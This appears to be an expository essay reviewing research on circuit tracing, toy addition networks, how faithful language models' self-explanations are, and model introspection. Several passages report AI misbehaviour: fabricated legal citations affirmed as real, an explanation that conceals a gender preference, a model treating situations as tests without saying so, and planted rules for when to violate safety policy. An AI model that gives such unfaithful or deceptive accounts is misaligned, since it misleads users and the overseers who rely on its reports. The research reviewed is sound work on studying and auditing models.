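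[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one bracket on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two digits and their sum, and features such as "6 plus 9" provide it.

The finished graph always gives exactly the same output as the model because its error nodes add whatever the rest of the graph fails to account for, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. Without such corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model in only about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones.

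### Testing the graph

A graph is therefore a hypothesis, and the researchers test it by interfering with the original model, which is the interventionists' test for causes. If a feature has the role the graph shows, suppressing it should change the later features and the answer accordingly.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole path for the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though, where the same reasoning would suggest 92, from 6 + 6, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the feature for "6 plus 9", the model spread its answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if little more than the estimate of size were left.

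The method also works outside arithmetic. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In more systematic tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect on the second of removing the first. But the effects of the same change in the substitute model and the real model diverged over successive layers. The graphs are good evidence about particular steps, such as the separate handling of the last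 digit, but weaker evidence about long chains of steps.

### Addition on a circle

Two years earlier, researchers had given a much more complete account of a far smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer. Its only task was to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network turned out to use trigonometry:

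1. It places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. It combines the two numbers a and b into a single angle, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
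4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and chooses the c with the highest score.

With only one circle, at k = 1, an answer that was wrong by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, which would leave little room for error. With the network's five circles, if all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

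This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before.

The explanation also helped with prediction. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon memorized them, but for thousands of rounds it failed on sums it had not seen. Then its accuracy on those sums rose quickly to almost 100 per cent, a phenomenon called grokking. Someone watching only the accuracy would not have expected the jump. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to measure, they found that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing steadily beforehand.

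Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The position on the ten-step circle gives the last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku may do something related, but some of the features in the 36 + 59 graph do not fit this description, such as one for sums that begin with 9.

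### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two slightly different networks to add modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. One seemed to add the angles, as Nanda's network did, and the researchers called this method the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, so it could not easily multiply one number's cosine by another's. They concluded that it instead computed the point halfway between the two numbers, and called this the Pizza algorithm.

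A clock face shows how this works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network can get the sum from the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint.

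The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. For numbers nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. The scores for a possible answer c under the two algorithms are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

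The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got only a third of the sums right with one circle but 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. This suggested that two networks can give the same answers by different algorithms.

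Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded trained networks from the original study and analysed all the neurons that shared a frequency together, instead of one at a time. The inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc of midpoints in both the Pizza network and the supposed Clock network, whereas a real Clock would have produced a circle. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

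This is a strong objection to the claim that one network adds angles and the other averages points. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much each network's scores depended on the distance between a and b, and found a large difference. The two networks may build the same disc and still compute the answer from it differently. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include when describing an algorithm.

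A broad enough description may cover nearly all these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that they all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

The terms used to describe a network also affect whether its method for multiplying is recognizable. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use all frequencies at once and to follow no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been looking for frequencies suited to addition. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents, so a network can turn multiplication into addition by representing each number by its exponent. Modulo 7, for instance,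 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the same weights are analysed in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies remain.

### Many explanations for one network

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza concerns two networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has a unique mechanistic explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. (Rule 90 applies XOR to a cell's two neighbours.) One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network it was carried out.

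The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". A reading was acceptable only if running the network and then translating gave the same result as translating and then running the algorithm, which is the same kind of condition as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable readings on average, making 45,543 explanations in all.

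They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results. To test a group, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

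Not all of these explanations are real rivals. If a circuit still computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed, that shows the circuit can do the computation, but not that the complete network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would require a reason for leaving out each omitted part. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test of what happens when someone changes the network's internal states.

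It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, because the networks tested were tiny and a language model has to use its neurons for many tasks. The problem persisted in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, though these layers were still very small. The result does show that more than one explanation of the same behavior can pass the field's usual tests.

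A related problem arises when researchers use networks to explain people. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found that several image networks predicted people's judgments of a picture's authenticity about equally well. But maps of which parts of the picture mattered to each network generally agreed only weakly.

### What circuit analysis can do in 2026

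Researchers have removed some limitations of the original graphs, which showed what information attention moved but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of why. In May 2025, Anthropic released its tools for use on other companies' models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images, although human experts still have to work out the final circuit. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models do the slow work of labelling and grouping features, so far for a single model and a limited set of tasks.

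Researchers at Goodfire think the substitute network may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with studies of how individual neurons work within circuits. If they are right, researchers can describe the model itself and will no longer need error nodes. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together.

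Other methods describe a model's internal activity without tracing the circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

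These successes have not led to a complete account of any large model, and two leading research teams no longer make that their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team used to aim to break models down completely into understandable components, but now concentrates on detecting and investigating unwanted behaviour, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

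### Which accounts compete

The best explanation of why the model and a pocket calculator both give 95 is that 36 + 59 is 95 and both add correctly. This explanation is at Marr's level of computational theory. An engineer who wants to know how the model adds needs the algorithm, which combines the sum's rough size with its last digit. To change the answer by intervening in the model, the engineer also needs the circuit. The weights give the exact output for any text, including texts where the model makes a mistake that no simpler account would predict. These accounts are compatible, just as Hofstadter's domino stays standing both because its neighbour never falls and because 641 is prime.

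Explanations at the same level can compete. For example, a network's neurons either form a disc of midpoints or they don't, and more measurements can settle that. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, and still found thousands that passed their tests. Any of these may be enough to predict or control the network, but someone who wants to know what it actually does needs a stricter test, and may have to accept that the answer isn't settled.

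Whether the model's own description competes with the others depends on what it is meant to explain. As a justification it is correct, because carrying the 1 is a sound way to show that the answer is 95. A cashier who recognizes a total at a glance might show a doubtful customer the same column sum. But Lindsey and colleagues had asked how the model got its answer, so the description is a claim about the algorithm, and it conflicts with the evidence. In column addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, but the model's estimate of size stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit. So accounts at different levels can explain different things and still constrain one another, since a finding about the circuit can refute a claim about the algorithm.

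The description also did not work as a self-model of the addition, because the model produced it after giving the answer and so could not have used it to add. An explanation of why the model wrote that it carried the 1 would have to refer to how people explain addition, which the model had learned to imitate. Experiments on introspection test whether models can describe some of their other internal states more accurately.

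## Whether explanations help people predict language models

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computed the sum, so they could tell that it had not carried the 1. Such tracing takes expert work and often fails, so most people who ask a model for its reasons cannot compare those reasons with its computation. They can more easily check whether the reasons help them predict how the model will answer similar questions.

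This test uses one half of the symmetry thesis, the claim that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. If a model refuses someone a loan because her income is too low, it should approve a similar applicant who earns much more, and her hair colour should not affect the decision. Researchers call variants of the original question counterfactuals. They use the term counterfactual simulatability for how useful an explanation is for predicting the model's answers to these variants.

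### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old tenant who earns £1,800 a month, has been in her job for a year and owes £4,000 on a credit card. It gives the explanation "Her income is too low." An observer then predicts the model's answers for five other applicants, each of whom differs from her in one way. He predicts each answer twice, before and after reading the explanation:

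| What is different | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with it | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £3,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| Owns her home | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Ten years in her job | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Is 50 years old | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Has no card debt | refuse | refuse | approve |

Without the explanation he gets two of the five right, and with it he gets four. Let A₀ be his accuracy without the explanation and A₁ his accuracy with it. The gain is A₁ − A₀ = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A high A₀ leaves less room for improvement, so researchers may also divide the gain by that room:

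(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

The explanation removed two-thirds of his mistakes. One remained because the explanation omitted the debt, which also affected the model's output. A score of 1 would mean he made no mistakes after reading the explanation, and a negative score would mean the explanation misled him more often than it helped.

### How much models' own explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the normalized score and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered two-choice questions from seven public datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, and whether a car should swerve when someone would die either way.

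Counterfactual questions need to be plausible and close to the original. If researchers insert random words or let a language model edit the question freely, the result may describe a patient who makes no medical sense. If the new question is too remote, predicting the answer depends on information that the explanation doesn't contain. A model's explanation might be that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, but to predict how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues instead looked for real records in the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, except for the driving dilemmas, which needed a separate procedure. This gave them 7,000 pairs of questions.

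Five language models acted as the observer. Their average accuracy rose for each of the 18 models they tried to predict, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B, it rose from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, which removes 36 per cent of the mistakes. The normalized score ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Depending on the model, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. In one driving dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing the women would account for both answers, but nobody could have learned of it from the explanation.

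Unlike the example, most of the misleading explanations do not look like concealed bias. When the question was whether someone earned more than $50,000, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' main difficulty is describing how they use the features that matter to the task. The driving dilemmas still had the lowest average score, 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the dilemmas increased the observers' mistakes by about 30 per cent.

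Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers who had not read the explanation wrongly expected it to change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases. With the explanation, this fell to between 12 and 20 per cent. The two most accurate observers gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The score therefore reflects both the quality of an explanation and how well it suits a particular observer.

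### Is a stated explanation only another output?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's account of why it gave an answer is not an explanation. When someone asks for such an account, the model runs again without looking up the weights or internal activity that produced the answer. Sarkar therefore considers the reply an output like any other, and calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He gives the example of two New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited for them were real. ChatGPT replied that they were, but it had made them up.

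A model's explanation may contain information about why it gave its answer, even though Sarkar is right that the run that produces the explanation does not inspect the run that produced the answer. The same weights produce the answer, the explanation and the answer to the next question, so a model that relies on income when it judges applicants may also mention income when it writes about them. People are in a similar position, and Sarkar notes that they rarely mention neurons when they explain one another's behavior.

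Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation has any advantage over another model's. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude mentioned her pay, rank, age and education. They gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five observers predicted the answer correctly when they read the model's own explanation, and wrongly when they read the other model's.

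On average, though, the advantage was small. Explanations by GPT-5 models scored 35.9 per cent, and outsiders' explanations of the same answers scored 31.7 per cent. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It may be, but the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers was the sort of thing any capable model would write about such a patient or employee.

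This answers part of Sarkar's argument. He concluded that these explanations "just don't work" when people want to know how a model produced its output. That is too strong if people want to know which facts the output depended on, because an explanation can identify those facts correctly even if it misdescribes the algorithm. "Her income is too low" is a claim about what the decision depended on, and anyone can test it by changing the income. "I carried the 1" is a claim about the algorithm, and the gain in forecasting gives no reason to trust such claims.

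### Human readers and unplanned mistakes

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail. One had read that a mail carrier's job was less dangerous than some other jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

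The form of an explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used a language model as an observer to predict three small models that answered questions about a passage of text. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while a justification added afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Here too, much of the benefit carried over to other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the observer predicted Llama 3, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen models' short explanations helped more than their much longer reasoning. Observers may have less written reasoning to use in future, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes frontier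 models that increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

Models' explanations seem to help least with their stranger mistakes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched models' replies to real users for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a user's program contained a function that multiplied a random fraction by a number called `max`, rounded down and added a number called `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 replies Gemma 3 27B claimed that it returned numbers from 2 to 9. The names had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 replies when the researchers renamed the two numbers `a` and `b`.

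Observers then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models, which had no special training in explaining themselves, did not help. Neither did three tools that read a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used to audit Claude. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but their output hardly ever connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differed. This is plausible, since a model that judges a patient from a list of features can name the ones doctors usually consider, but there is no standard list of reasons for misreading a function.

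### Models with a planted rule

A model's explanation is hard to assess when nobody knows the real reason for its behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore built 720 models whose reasons they knew:

1. They drew up a random decision rule that used between one and four of ten pieces of information, called fields. A model that decides whether to violate a safety policy might answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.
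2. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100,000 examples, and kept it if it followed the rule in more than 95 per cent of new cases.
3. They trained a third of the models to state the true rule as their reason, and a third to state a false rule that used entirely different fields. The rest learned only to answer.

For each model, an observer saw ten inputs with the model's answers, and in most conditions also the output of one tool for those inputs. The observer, a language model, wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The baseline was an observer who saw only the ten inputs and answers. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

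| What the observer had besides the ten answers | Model gives no reason | Model gives the true reason | Model gives a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

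Reading the models' reasons worked better than any tool when those reasons were true. When they were missing or false, only two related tools, gradients and relevance patching, reliably helped, improving on the baseline by about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the numbers that represent a word in the input changed slightly. Relevance patching refines the same idea. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that people can label, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, the method behind the graph of 36 + 59.

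To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule, for one group of models. The share was 56 per cent for relevance patching and 19 per cent for gradients, but at most about 2 per cent for the other tools they examined. Scores from several of those other tools mainly reflected which field was being scored. These tools could show that the model had registered the level of oversight, for example, but not whether that information affected its decision.

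Even the successful tools found only part of the rule. Relevance patching identified the right fields much better than the baseline did, but someone who knows that risk matters still does not know that the cut-off is 70. When the rule had four fields, every method was right only about 57 to 61 per cent of the time, not far above guessing.

Looking inside the models also helped less than the table suggests. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that took a majority vote among many decision trees consistent with the ten answers. It used no information from inside the model, but it scored 77.1 per cent when the models gave no reason and 78.5 per cent when they gave a false one, almost as much as relevance patching. However, the researchers knew what kind of rule the program should look for, which someone auditing an ordinary model would not know.

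Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed with real systems. That worry is reasonable, but the researchers who studied addition followed up a tool's output with their own experiments, which Zhong and colleagues' observers could not do.

### A false explanation that predicts, and a true one that does not

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how a model works should meet three standards used in other sciences. They should be falsifiable (some experiment could prove them wrong), reproducible (researchers find the same mechanism in new runs and on new data) and predictive (they lead to correct expectations about cases nobody has tried). Lee, Liu and colleagues compare four common families of methods and judge that none meets all three standards.

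One of their examples shows why correct predictions are not enough to show that an explanation is right. A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it writes "el doctor". Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, and that in the training text all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may be detecting men, or it may be detecting doctors, which would suggest a bias. Both explanations predict its activity perfectly on this text. Only a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male nurse, can show which is right. The many explanations of the tiny XOR network raised the same problem.

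A false explanation can therefore give correct predictions. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in columns will correctly predict its answer of 95, along with its answers to many other sums. Seeing more correct answers would not expose the mistake. A good test has to vary whatever the explanation is about. Changing the applicant's income is enough to test a claim about income, but testing a claim about the algorithm also requires changes inside the model.

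A true explanation can also score zero, so a low score is a reason to call an explanation unhelpful, but not false. A complete record of the model's operations would be true, but a person who tried to read it would predict no better than before. A short, true explanation also scores zero if the observer would have guessed correctly without it, and "it depends on the risk" may score very low if it doesn't include the cut-off.

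How much it matters whether an explanation is true depends on what it is for. A bank that only needs to forecast the model's next hundred decisions can use a false explanation that predicts them, though that explanation may fail without warning when the applicants change. An applicant who wants to know why the model refused her needs a true explanation, even if it doesn't help her predict anyone else's result.

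## Language models that predict and describe themselves

A language model's description of itself may be accurate only because it fits most language models, much as a horoscope that calls its reader "sometimes too self-critical" fits almost everyone. The description "tries to be helpful and occasionally makes things up" is accurate, but any system trained on enough text about AI assistants could produce it. An accurate self-description is evidence of a self-model only if general knowledge of such systems would have produced a wrong one.

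By late 2026 researchers had found such evidence only in narrow tasks. Models can learn to predict small features of their next answer, and some can detect when researchers alter their internal activity. Models describe their own general habits no better than those of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that models can have special access to themselves for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

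### Descriptions that fit any assistant

The broadest test so far covers nine kinds of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how nine models behaved in many situations and asked them to predict the results. For example, they recorded how often each model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user objected, subject by subject. They scored predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly with the real ones and 0 if the two are unrelated:

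| Who predicts, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, from its own earlier results | 0.19 |
| Another model, from the same earlier results | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
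| Average of what other models say about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average of how other models really behave | 0.53 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. When the models had the exact questions, their answers correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

A result like this would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know about each one. Models are nearly alike in which exam subjects they find hard. But on the tests of company policy, most of the variation that could be measured reliably was specific to each model, and the models' self-descriptions still did not capture it.

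The one clear effect of the word "you" was on harmful behaviour, for which models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 described themselves no better than smaller ones, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

### The test of privileged access

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger, which a person can usually recognise in herself without watching her own behaviour. To test whether a language model has privileged access, researchers train it and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model can.

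Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the test in this form:

1. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 questions about what it would do, with its real behaviour as the answers.
2. They trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of questions and answers about Llama.
3. They asked both models about Llama's behaviour on kinds of task that were not in the training.

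A typical task was to predict the second letter of the model's answer if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted it (36.6 per cent), so greater ability cannot explain the advantage of self-prediction. More examples did not close the gap. In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude, without giving it any description of the change. Its predictions about itself then matched the new behaviour more often (35.4 per cent) than the old (21.7 per cent).

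The ability was narrow. Models failed to predict how long their answer would be, what they would call the main character of a story, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly in 74.5 per cent of those cases, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly in 76.5 per cent.

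Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then reporting the second letter. This would explain why it fails on a story, which it can't compose in a single step.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model can predict itself better than another model does without introspecting. Models trained on different data may predict each other badly simply because they differ. Similarly, a Glaswegian can guess another Glaswegian's choice of words better than a Londoner can, without any access to the other's mind. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models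 explained most of a model's advantage in reporting on itself.

This objection is strong against the comparison of Llama with GPT-4o, but weaker against the second experiment, in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed and its predictions changed to match. But self-simulation would produce that result too. If someone answers "What would you say?" by silently saying it, they learn what they would say but nothing about how they arrive at it.

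Later tests have mostly gone against privileged access:

- Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change each other's behaviour and their own. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- A model can sometimes work out its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model can work it out equally well from the same text.
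- In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models tried to name in advance the considerations on which a forecast would turn. They were about one percentage point more accurate for their own forecasts than for another model's.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports that models can fail to predict their own answers even to simple problems. Adding a short misleading remark to a school arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would change, both answered no. Training on such questions improved several smaller models' predictions, but Qwen sometimes learned to predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

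Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models and found the same improvement. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46 to 74 per cent correct on questions about its next answer, but its descriptions of its general habits hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar's plausible but untested explanation is that what a model is about to say is already present in the computation that will produce it, so training only has to connect the report to it. They add that no single computation contains a general habit, such as how often the model gives in across thousands of conversations.

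### Noticing a planted thought

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and see whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first reported such experiments in 2025, using Anthropic's Claude models. He counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- It is accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 fails here.
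- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so fails here.
- The model doesn't infer the state by reading what it has already written.
- The model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate the neurons for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may simply have blurted out the word.

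Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and it had to name the concept.

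Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the most effective strength and network layer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards "yes". In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

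Researchers have since reproduced the detection in several open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how it works in Gemma 3 27B. One group of features normally makes the model answer "no". Other features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the first group, so the model answers "yes". Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 42 per cent of the time whether or not there was one.

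That later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar gap in an open model, where the injection was detectable in the output probabilities even though the written answer was that there had been none.

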